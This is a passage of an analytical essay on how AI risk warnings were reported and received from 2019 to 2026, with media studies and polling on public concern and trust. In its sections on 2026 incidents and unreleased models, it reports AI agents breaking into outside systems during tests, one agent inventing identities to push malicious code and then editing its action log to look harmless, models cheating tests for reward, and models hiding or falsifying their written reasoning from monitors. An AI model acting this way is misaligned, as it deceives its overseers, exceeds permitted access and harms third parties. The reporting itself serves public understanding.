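The most frequent change was in who does the harm. OpenAI's GPT-2 post was about people who might use a text generator to deceive others, but the headlines described the generator itself as dangerous. Google's researchers worried that users would misread a chatbot, while the public debated whether the chatbot had feelings. OpenAI's directors complained about their chief executive, and within a week people were discussing an algorithm. The change matters because a fraud law or a new chief executive may deal with a human failing, but neither seems likely to do much about a machine with its own plans.

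Conditions also tended to disappear. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will build a superhuman AI within ten years, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if they do. (Both figures are invented.) The chance of a disaster from this cause is then

$$0.10\times 0.50=0.05.$$

Reporting only the 50 per cent makes the warning ten times stronger, even if every word is quoted accurately. In *Ask Me Anything*, Jascha Bareis calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase borrowed from Alfred Nordmann. Nordmann was criticising people who speculate about human enhancement, but the phrase also fits headlines, which have little room for conditions.

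Once the condition is gone, a forecast about future systems easily becomes a description of the present one. Musk mentioned "dangerously strong AI" right alongside praise for ChatGPT. Some OpenAI staff hoped that Q* would lead to AGI, and people online decided that it already had. In the pause letter, the shift was already in the original text, which called existing chatbots "digital minds".

Several warnings lost most of their content. The pause letter covered propaganda and jobs as well as loss of control, and many of its signatories worried mainly about problems like phishing and cloned voices, but people remember it as a warning about doomsday. Dan Hendrycks deliberately left practical proposals out of the extinction statement so that more experts would sign. They did sign, and the statement named a single catastrophe without explaining how it might happen.

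The versions that people repeated also mostly left out the published doubts. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't sure about withholding GPT-2, Lemoine's own document stated that nobody could settle whether LaMDA was sentient, and Reuters said that it couldn't verify what Q* could do.

### Alarmed researchers and reassuring companies

Some of the most frightening statements reached the public more or less intact. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "literally everyone on Earth will die", Altman said "lights out for all of us", and Ian Hogarth chose the term "God-like AI" himself. In 2019 the most alarming prediction about GPT-2 came from Jeremy Howard, a researcher outside OpenAI, not from a reporter.

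According to Thais, one reason researchers exaggerate is that investors in AI expect quick returns. This creates a "novelty trap" in which researchers gain by overstating how new and fast their work is and by saying less about its safety. The trap explains boasting better than it explains warnings, because it gives researchers good reason to play down the dangers.

Companies often played down what their models could do. Altman called the excitement about GPT-3 "way too much" and told people not to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Google denied that LaMDA was sentient and fired the man who said it was. A warning could also become milder when repeated, as when Senator Richard Blumenthal interpreted Altman's old sentence about the greatest threat to humanity as being about jobs.

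### Bareis's four building blocks

Bareis, of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, asked how chatbots came to seem so powerful in a study covering November 2022 to August 2024. He looked at the websites of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, IBM's WatsonX and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. He read posts, blogs and interviews by 17 prominent figures, all men, including Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom. He also searched the *New York Times* for three terms, which gave 866 results with some duplicates, and picked 86 articles, mostly about what chatbots could do.

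Bareis then looked for recurring metaphors, motifs and stage effects, and sorted them into four building blocks of hype. In "strategic ignorance", companies let people treat a program that predicts text as a store of knowledge. "The weird and eerie" is the thrill of a machine that seems to have a dark side, as in Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing. In "the battle", product launches are presented as a war between technology giants. "Crossing the line of the normal" covers the promise of salvation by machine and the threat of an apocalypse. He puts the pause letter and the extinction statement in this last group.

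In his account, prominent people start the hype, but they need journalists to spread it, politicians to respond and an audience that enjoys it. The extinction statement drew such a political response in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted its phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament.

Bareis's most useful finding is that the *Times* used the language of battle more than the chief executives did, which goes against the idea that such language comes from executives. One of the paper's headlines referred to an "A.I. Arms Race", while Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". Pichai had his own reasons to dislike the word, since Google had just fallen behind.

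The study is limited as evidence about the press because it uses one newspaper and Bareis chose the articles by hand. He illustrates each building block with quotations and headlines but doesn't count how often it occurs, so a reader can't tell whether the arms-race headline was typical of the 86 articles, let alone of other newspapers. Someone else might also sort the same passages differently. The websites only partly support his claim that companies promised an all-knowing machine. OpenAI and Meta invited people to ask ChatGPT and Meta AI "anything", but Bareis notes that the pages for Gemini, WatsonX and Le Chat contained no exaggerated promises.

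Bareis's definition of hype has a deeper problem. He defines it as the emotional staging and circulation of a development that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", then counts warnings of catastrophe as hype, mainly because they are speculative and sound like science fiction. But the two sides disagree about whether the warnings are implausible, and a study of rhetoric can't settle that. He also compares people who spread hype to Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who doesn't care whether his statements are true. This may fit some of the 17 men, but it is a poor description of Hinton, who left a job at Google before he began to speak freely about the dangers.

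Bareis treats a question as a claim, a change he might have criticised in others. He writes that Bostrom had begun to "fabulate" about chatbots on their way to sentience, and as evidence he quotes the headline of an interview, "What if A.I. Sentience Is a Question of Degree?"

His claim that the open letters silenced discussion of present harms is also too strong, given the pause letter's question about propaganda and the results of the Zurich experiments on headlines. He recommends ignoring people who spread hype or, if critics must respond, attacking their standing to speak instead of the plausibility of what they say. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would find out which warnings were right.

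### What counts of news articles show

Larger studies can measure how common the frightening stories were. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The articles date from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Because the sample is limited to free sites, it excludes the *New York Times* and happens to include coverage that Bareis left out.

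The team used software to label the "frames" in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A frame is a stock situation with roles to fill, such as a warning, which involves someone who warns and something they warn about. Coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. The study's summary gives the rise as tenfold, but these figures show about a sixfold rise. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

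That last rise is less impressive than it looks. The average article also mentioned AI more often after the launch, 11.8 times instead of 8.8, which gave it more chances to include a word such as "risk". If each mention had simply kept its old chance of coming with a danger frame, independently of the others, the share of articles would have risen to about

$$1-(1-0.377)^{11.8/8.8}\approx 0.47,$$

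which is slightly more than the real figure. This is only a rough calculation, because danger words cluster in certain articles.

The other results are better evidence of a change in tone. Danger frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all frames, and frames of warning became up to three times as common. Two people also read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 per cent of those from after it. The other put the figures at 31 and 67.5 per cent. In the remaining sentences, there was no clear risk, the risks and benefits were about equal, or AI was helping against some other danger.

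Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this to particular dangers, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about threats from AI that gave no indication of what might happen also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. This is good evidence that warnings lost their details on the way to the public. The articles studied end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so that statement can't have caused much of the change.

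The study gives less support to the idea that journalists increasingly described AI as a mind. The share of sentences that describe "AI" as thinking, knowing or speaking fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent, although the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. The study did not count pronouns or human names used for AI, so it would miss a sentence about what Sydney wanted.

Stories about the end of humanity were a minority wherever researchers counted them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared news about AI's risks in six regions of the world. Existential threats were most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent. In another region, harms to society made up 50.9 per cent, legal and rights-related risks 32.9 per cent and existential risks 6.7 per cent. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks, such as police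 use of unreliable face recognition, increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most of the Swedish articles made no central argument about risk.

In Pedersen's small sample of 55 articles that touched on education, 18 discussed job losses and only 6 treated AI as human.

Coverage in some fields was too positive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was mostly positive and became more so. Discussions of risk were mostly about wrong information, and they rarely explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up. TikTok and Reddit users were the most interested in well-being and mental health and said the least about risks. So this audience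 heard only in part about the first limitation OpenAI had listed for ChatGPT, its plausible false answers, and heard very little about the reason for it.

The same was probably true of the years before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues report that most studies of that period found a favourable tone overall, though it was becoming slightly more negative. The GPT-2 headlines were therefore unusual for their time. Counting articles has a serious weakness here, because it gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people open. The god-in-a-box framing could be rare in the press and still be what many people remember.

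### Hacking, fraud and propaganda

Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that AI would make attacks cheaper by saving human labour, and OpenAI applied the same reasoning to GPT-2. The prediction has come true in hacking almost exactly as they described it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software, originally written to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These programs search thoroughly, work fast and cost little to run.

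The programs used no new kind of attack. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The programs were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

The timing was much harder to predict. Brundage and colleagues had considered only technology that was plausible within five years, and the marked rise came more than eight years after their report. In the autumn of 2026 software companies were issuing record numbers of security patches, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen one on 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise'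 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the rise and dated it to September, so the lack of an observed rise in October had not shown that the warnings were hype.

In December the NCSC sounded more worried. It warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning is compatible with its November post, which was about cheap tools criminals already had.

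The warnings about fraud and propaganda are harder to judge. Machine-written text has become fluent and cheap to produce, as OpenAI predicted in 2019, but it is hard to know whether it deceives people on a large scale because the most successful fakes go unidentified. The growing number of articles about AI fraud shows that reporters were worried, but it doesn't measure how many victims there were. The strongest version of the warning, Howard's fear that machine prose would "drown out all other speech", has not come true.

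### Attachment to chatbots

The LaMDA paper and "Stochastic Parrots" both predicted that people would see a person behind fluent text, and Lemoine was an early example. Zhou and colleagues point to newer reports that link chatbots to suicides and crimes, and to public discussion of "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop or deepen in conversation with a chatbot. These reports confirm that the danger exists, but they don't establish how common it is or how many of those people would have come to harm anyway.

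This warning was among the most accurate of the period, and it may have been the most distorted by the time it reached the public. Google's researchers gave it a few sentences near the end of a technical paper. Five months later, millions of people heard about LaMDA through a story about whether it had feelings. That story was more exciting than the warning but less useful to people who would soon spend hours talking to chatbots.

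### Agents outside their test environments

The incidents of 2026 came closest to the old idea of a machine that escapes confinement. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies in December, though a spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked them for information. The EU's AI Act exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during tests.

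Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Martin reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. This was more ordinary than the escapes in stories about boxed superintelligence, where the machine gets out by persuading its keeper.

In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute set agents a hacking challenge. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried persuasion, inventing online identities to approach someone who had no part in the test.

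This person helped maintain real open-source software, and the agent pressured them to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited the record of its actions to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters and made mistakes in some of the instructions. The magazine still headed its article with the news that agents had gone "rogue" again, so the habit of presenting the danger as coming from the machine rather than from people has survived.

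Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to that word because it hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She sees an old problem, in which a system reaches its goal by a shortcut its designers didn't intend, much like the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that switches off its camera. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety laboratory Apollo Research, was more worried. He pointed out that agents from several developers had behaved this way, even though the companies stood to gain billions by preventing it.

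Mitchell is right about the word, but her summary doesn't cover the runs in which agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. Those runs support Hobbhahn. The researchers who warned that developers might be unable to control capable systems reliably were therefore correct, and their warning didn't depend on the systems being conscious, feeling hatred or wanting to be free.

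### Warnings that failed and warnings nobody can yet test

Some alarming claims were wrong. Andy Jones's 2020 forecast of a sudden rush to far larger models was much too early, and no one has shown that OpenAI had a hidden AGI in November 2023. Some reassuring claims were also wrong, including the prediction in "Stochastic Parrots" that better scores on language tests would not bring anyone closer to machines that understand.

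The warning about extinction is still untested, because it concerned AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and pursues its own aims. Humanity's survival to December 2026 counts against anyone who expected GPT-4 to cause disaster, but hardly any of the signatories had predicted that. Repeating the warning more loudly in 2023 didn't make it more likely to be true, and the failure of one company's sandbox doesn't prove it.

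The incidents of 2026 bear on one step in Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that people would get no chance to learn from a first failure with a superhuman AI. His critics could reply that smaller failures would come first and teach people what to fix. Smaller failures have now come first, as the critics expected, but how much people learn from them is less certain. When the British agents went beyond their instructions, the institute had no system built to monitor the test in real time. It found out because a general system detected unusual network traffic.

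## Ridicule and trust in AI developers, 2019 to 2026

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 59 per cent of Americans in February 2026 had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. The heads of several AI companies had warned of that threat for years. Many people therefore distrust AI developers but share at least some of their fear.

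Some people online made fun of AI developers for exaggerating the danger of AI, and others for building it despite calling it dangerous. A joke about Sam Altman doesn't show whether the person who made it trusts OpenAI or thinks AI is safe.

### Mockery online

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several people who still worked at the laboratories replied that he was right.

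Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted their posts with sarcastic comments. When Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that nobody had a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself, Zeteo thanked her for the warning and asked whether she bore any responsibility for "this mess". Zeteo accepted the warning but complained that these people had kept quiet for so long while they kept working. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, ridiculed Coxon that week because he thought AI could not do what Coxon feared.

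Judging by the replies and likes, readers may have been harder on the people who had stayed. Coxon's best-known post had about 1,300 replies and 119,000 likes, or about one reply for every 90 likes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had collected examples of Bing's bad behaviour in 2023, posted his agreement and got one reply for every 12 likes. On Twitter, a high proportion of replies often means that people are arguing with a post. The measure is crude, because replies can also be questions or support, and some of Coxon's readers probably replied to other posts in his thread.

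Pollsters seldom ask about ridicule. Pew Research Center came closest in February 2026, when it asked Americans who don't use chatbots why they don't. Fear of other people's judgement was a major reason for 3 per cent and not a reason for 85 per cent. The question was about scorn for users, not developers, but the answers suggest that jokes about AI don't keep many people away from it.

### Concern before and after ChatGPT

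The longest useful series on concern comes from Pew, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, in per cent:

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
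| July–August 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

Only the first survey, in 2021, took place before ChatGPT's launch, and the second followed two weeks after it, in 2022. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The 2022 survey used the current wording and had almost the same result, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the later jump.

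Concern rose by 14 percentage points in less than eight months. Bing's threats, the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement all came in that period, but the warnings may not explain the rise. Millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time in those months and read about cheating and lost jobs, and the survey question doesn't refer to extinction or even danger. The figure then hardly moved for three years. The June 2026 survey, of 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 points, came before Coxon's resignation.

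The trend was less steep in Britain. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults.

Survey questions about the end of humanity draw high levels of concern, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. A YouGov survey in December 2025, nine months before Coxon became publicly known, found 75 per cent of Britons concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. The Center for AI Safety cited an American figure of 61 per cent in 2023. The panic of September 2026 may therefore explain less of that month's high figures than it seemed to.

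Headlines also overstated the result of one American poll that September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a wire story in the Express Tribune, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what seems to be the same result as fear. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll, probably the same one, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it.

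The Quinnipiac poll found that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. The public's main worry in 2026 was therefore fairly close to the one OpenAI's researchers had described in the GPT-2 post seven years earlier. In the days after Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and that they wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

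### Trust in the companies

No comparable survey series on trust predates ChatGPT. Gallup's begins in 2023 and Pew's question about companies in 2024, so these surveys can't show whether GPT-2, GPT-3 or LaMDA reduced trust in their developers.

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 people how much confidence they had in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Thirty-eight per cent answered "not too much" and 21 per cent "none", a total of 59 per cent. The total was the same in August 2024, when the figures were 39 and 20 per cent.

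Gallup and Bentley University ask adults, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2023, 21 per cent said "a lot" or "some". Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reported a rise to 31 per cent in a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults, and its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported a fall to 27 per cent in 2026. Trust rose in the two years after the extinction statement and was still above its 2023 level in 2026. However, the question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications with it, so the answers are only partly about developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

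The non-profit Sentience Institute asked more pointed questions in its AIMS survey of American adults. It surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in the spring of 2023 and another 1,099 that summer. In 2023 it asked whether people trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. According to IT Brief UK, 23 per cent did, 49 per cent did not and 29 per cent were unsure. The institute also found that 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. It repeated AIMS in late 2024 with two separate samples, of 1,099 and 1,510 people, to compare the panels that researchers commonly use (Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*). This was sensible because results can differ as much between two panels as between two years.

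Quinnipiac asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. The share saying yes was 5 per cent in both April 2025 and March 2026, while the share saying no rose from 37 to 47 per cent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Most of the increase matches a fall in the share who said they didn't know enough to answer, so people seem to have been making up their minds, with few deciding in the industry's favour.

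Anthropic's own survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 produced a less favourable figure, according to a summary by the news site Tokenfeed, *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But a person could think a company is honest and still want someone else to make those decisions.

Distrust of AI developers has not stopped people from using their products. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a survey in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States that repeated one from the year before. Between the two surveys, the share of people who used AI every week to get information rose from 11 to 24 per cent.

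### Distrusting the messenger and believing the message

Can the same person distrust AI companies and believe their warnings? Plenty must come close. If the 59 per cent who lacked confidence in the companies and the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival had come from the same sample, the overlap would have to be at least

$$0.59+0.73-1=0.32,$$

or about a third of adults, even if the two groups overlapped as little as arithmetic allows. They came from different samples seven months apart, so this is only a rough guide. Being "concerned" about a potential threat is also weaker than believing what Hubinger believes.

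In August 2024 Democrats and Republicans had about the same confidence in AI companies, but by February 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked it. Worry about AI causing human extinction split in a similar way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

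"Liberal" and "Democrat" aren't the same category, and the dates differ, but the side of American politics that became more suspicious of the companies also became more afraid of what they are building. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who distrust the developers dismiss their warnings. It makes sense if people treat the warnings as an admission, because someone who thinks a company is reckless has more reason to worry when it claims to be building something powerful.

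### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Critics of OpenAI have long argued that its alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 made later warnings less credible. The best test of this claim came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks, that it had decided "not to make it generally available". Instead, it gave access to about 40 chosen organisations through an arrangement called Project Glasswing.

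The announcement of Claude Mythos immediately reminded commentators of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) began by recalling that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and that "the industry rolled its eyes". In his newsletter *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Rod Trent asked whether the announcement was carefully crafted hype and said such claims were like catnip to the technology press. Programmers on Hacker News brought up GPT-2 as a taunt.

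The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headline writers, not OpenAI, but seven years later The Decoder, a specialist publication, quoted it as OpenAI's own. Trent put the same phrase in quotation marks as typical of such announcements, just before giving the drier sentence Anthropic had actually written.

An *Entrepreneur* article headlined *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'* (Small, 2026) also repeated an older mistake by attributing an outsider's words to an AI developer. The quotation came from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher outside the company. The most alarming line about GPT-2 in 2019 also came from an outsider, Jeremy Howard, but reporters correctly attributed it to him.

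The two cases differed most in their evidence. OpenAI had offered little more than striking samples of text in February 2019. Anthropic had thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, which the software's maintainers could check. The Decoder and The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) both made this point. The Algorithmic Bridge's writer called the caution over GPT-2 "born out of ignorance" and noted that many of the same researchers had since moved to Anthropic. He had never decided whether the GPT-2 episode was a gimmick, though he leaned towards thinking it sincere.

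Sceptics had a better argument in June. On the 9th, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market flotation just over a week earlier. The timing was suspicious because the danger seemed to end when the company needed customers. But it also fits a delay meant to give others time to repair their software, since such a delay is supposed to end, and Anthropic still restricted another new model, Mythos 5, to partners it had vetted.

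How much should one false alarm count against the next warning? Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the companies that issue warnings are careful, and seven in ten of their warnings prove right. The other half use warnings as advertising, and one in ten prove right. Someone who knows nothing else about a company should give its warning a probability of

$$0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.1=0.40.$$

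Then the company's first warning turns out to be false. Careful companies produce false alarms only a third as often as the others (30 per cent of warnings against 90), so the chance that this one is careful falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Its second warning deserves

$$0.25\times 0.7+0.75\times 0.1=0.25.$$

So the taunt has some logic, but the drop is modest, and a list of real security flaws should easily outweigh it. The calculation also assumes that the first alarm was false and came from the same company, but OpenAI had written that it wasn't sure about GPT-2, and Anthropic did not exist in 2019.

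Research on other kinds of warning suggests that false alarms are harmful. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used a forecasting system's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Making false alarms somewhat rarer did little to improve their decisions, while telling them the probability of frost helped more. That supports including uncertainty in warnings, as OpenAI did in 2019.

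Tornado warnings come often and from one source, and people learn within the hour whether they were right. The warning about GPT-2 was a single case that most people never followed. Even in December 2022, after ChatGPT's launch, only 26 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about AI of any kind. A cry-wolf effect is therefore plausible among programmers and technology journalists, who remember GPT-2 and influence what others read. It seems unlikely among the general public, whose concern about AI rose. That concern might have risen further without the GPT-2 warning, but surveys cannot show whether it would have.

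### Coxon and his critics

Besides complaining about two employers, Coxon wrote in his thread that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said executives and senior researchers often "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

This reverses the usual accusation that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. Hubinger backed him up, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a one per cent better chance of survival, and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less sure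 about extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

Their bosses largely agreed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, report that Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed and published an essay on 12 September calling for slower progress. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the essay. Samrat X and Sharma rightly conclude that the executives may be serving themselves and that the danger may also be real.

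The replies are strong evidence that some people at the laboratories are not pretending. They are weaker evidence of what most employees think, because people who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post. Thomas gave up nothing by offering his shares, as Zeteo pointed out, whereas Coxon had at least given up his job.

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students arguments about the powers of the courts and attributed them to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts and had almost no effect when he argued for weaker ones. This suggests that audiences discount self-interested arguments and give speakers credit for arguing against their own interest. Coxon benefits from this, but Amodei's case is ambiguous, since people disagree about whether warning of catastrophe hurts an AI company or helps it.

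In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objected that interviewers treated their sincerity as evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Ball thought any newspaper reader could have said as much. He also complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where his 10 per cent came from.

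Both complaints are fair. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Zeteo reported only the first remark and presented it as an unqualified endorsement. Ball also left out the second remark when he discussed the interview again in *Prospect*, although it would have supported his argument.

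Ball is less convincing about the Hugging Face incident. He cites Melanie Mitchell's points that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and adds that the operators could have stopped the model at any time "had they been paying attention". But their inattention is much of what worries people like Coxon. *Halloween 2026* (2026), in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, adds that about 700 agents took part in the break-in. OpenAI said monitoring software would have caught it more than a day in advance, but the company had not used the software on those tests. The article concludes that the answer is better engineering, not a pause.

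In October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball made the larger claim that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. His own article counts against this, because he mentions Bostrom's book, Stephen Hawking's warnings and Yudkowsky, and none of these men was selling a language model. The companies did make the story far more prominent, and their employees now get attention that Yudkowsky seldom got. Ball is right to question that attention, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse.

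Zitron (2026) is much ruder in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, calling Coxon's warnings specious and saying that Coxon does not really care about the actual harms of AI, such as chatbots that encouraged suicide and gas turbines that pollute Black neighbourhoods. He quotes the journalist Emily Forlini, who observed that Coxon had produced no emails, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. These omissions seriously weaken a whistleblower's account. Coxon had also told CBS that the danger didn't look very different from *Terminator*, so the press did not invent that comparison.

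Zitron's claim about Coxon's feelings is guesswork. His distinction between a model and the programs it writes is better supported. Coxon had talked of an AI making ten thousand copies of itself, and Zitron replied that a large model takes up terabytes of memory. The programs that restarted after deletion in the Hugging Face incident were small tools the agents had built, not copies of the models. Zitron's broader view, that AI can't do the kind of thing Coxon describes, looked weaker by November, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof shows that the laboratories have systems well beyond what their critics could test in September, though it doesn't show that an AI could escape.

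### Employees and unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) gives a detailed summary.

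They described two technical difficulties. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers also watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to Axios's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

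Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the employees' fears. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and "many" is vague. The sources were also talking about models that outsiders can't examine. Their account still supports Coxon's description of private fear, and they are suspicious of the same executives whom the public distrusts. Employees who accuse management of putting profit before safety are unlikely to be trying to generate publicity for the company.

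Parekh suggests that such warnings sound absurd to outsiders because they use weaker models, and use them far less, than researchers do. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time, from a weaker model. Someone whose chatbot has just made mistakes in a spreadsheet will naturally laugh at a person who calls AI terrifying, though they are talking about different systems.

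### Other reasons for distrust

The surveys record how people feel about AI but not why. Respondents who lack confidence in AI companies may never have heard of GPT-2 or Coxon, and several other causes would explain the same answers.

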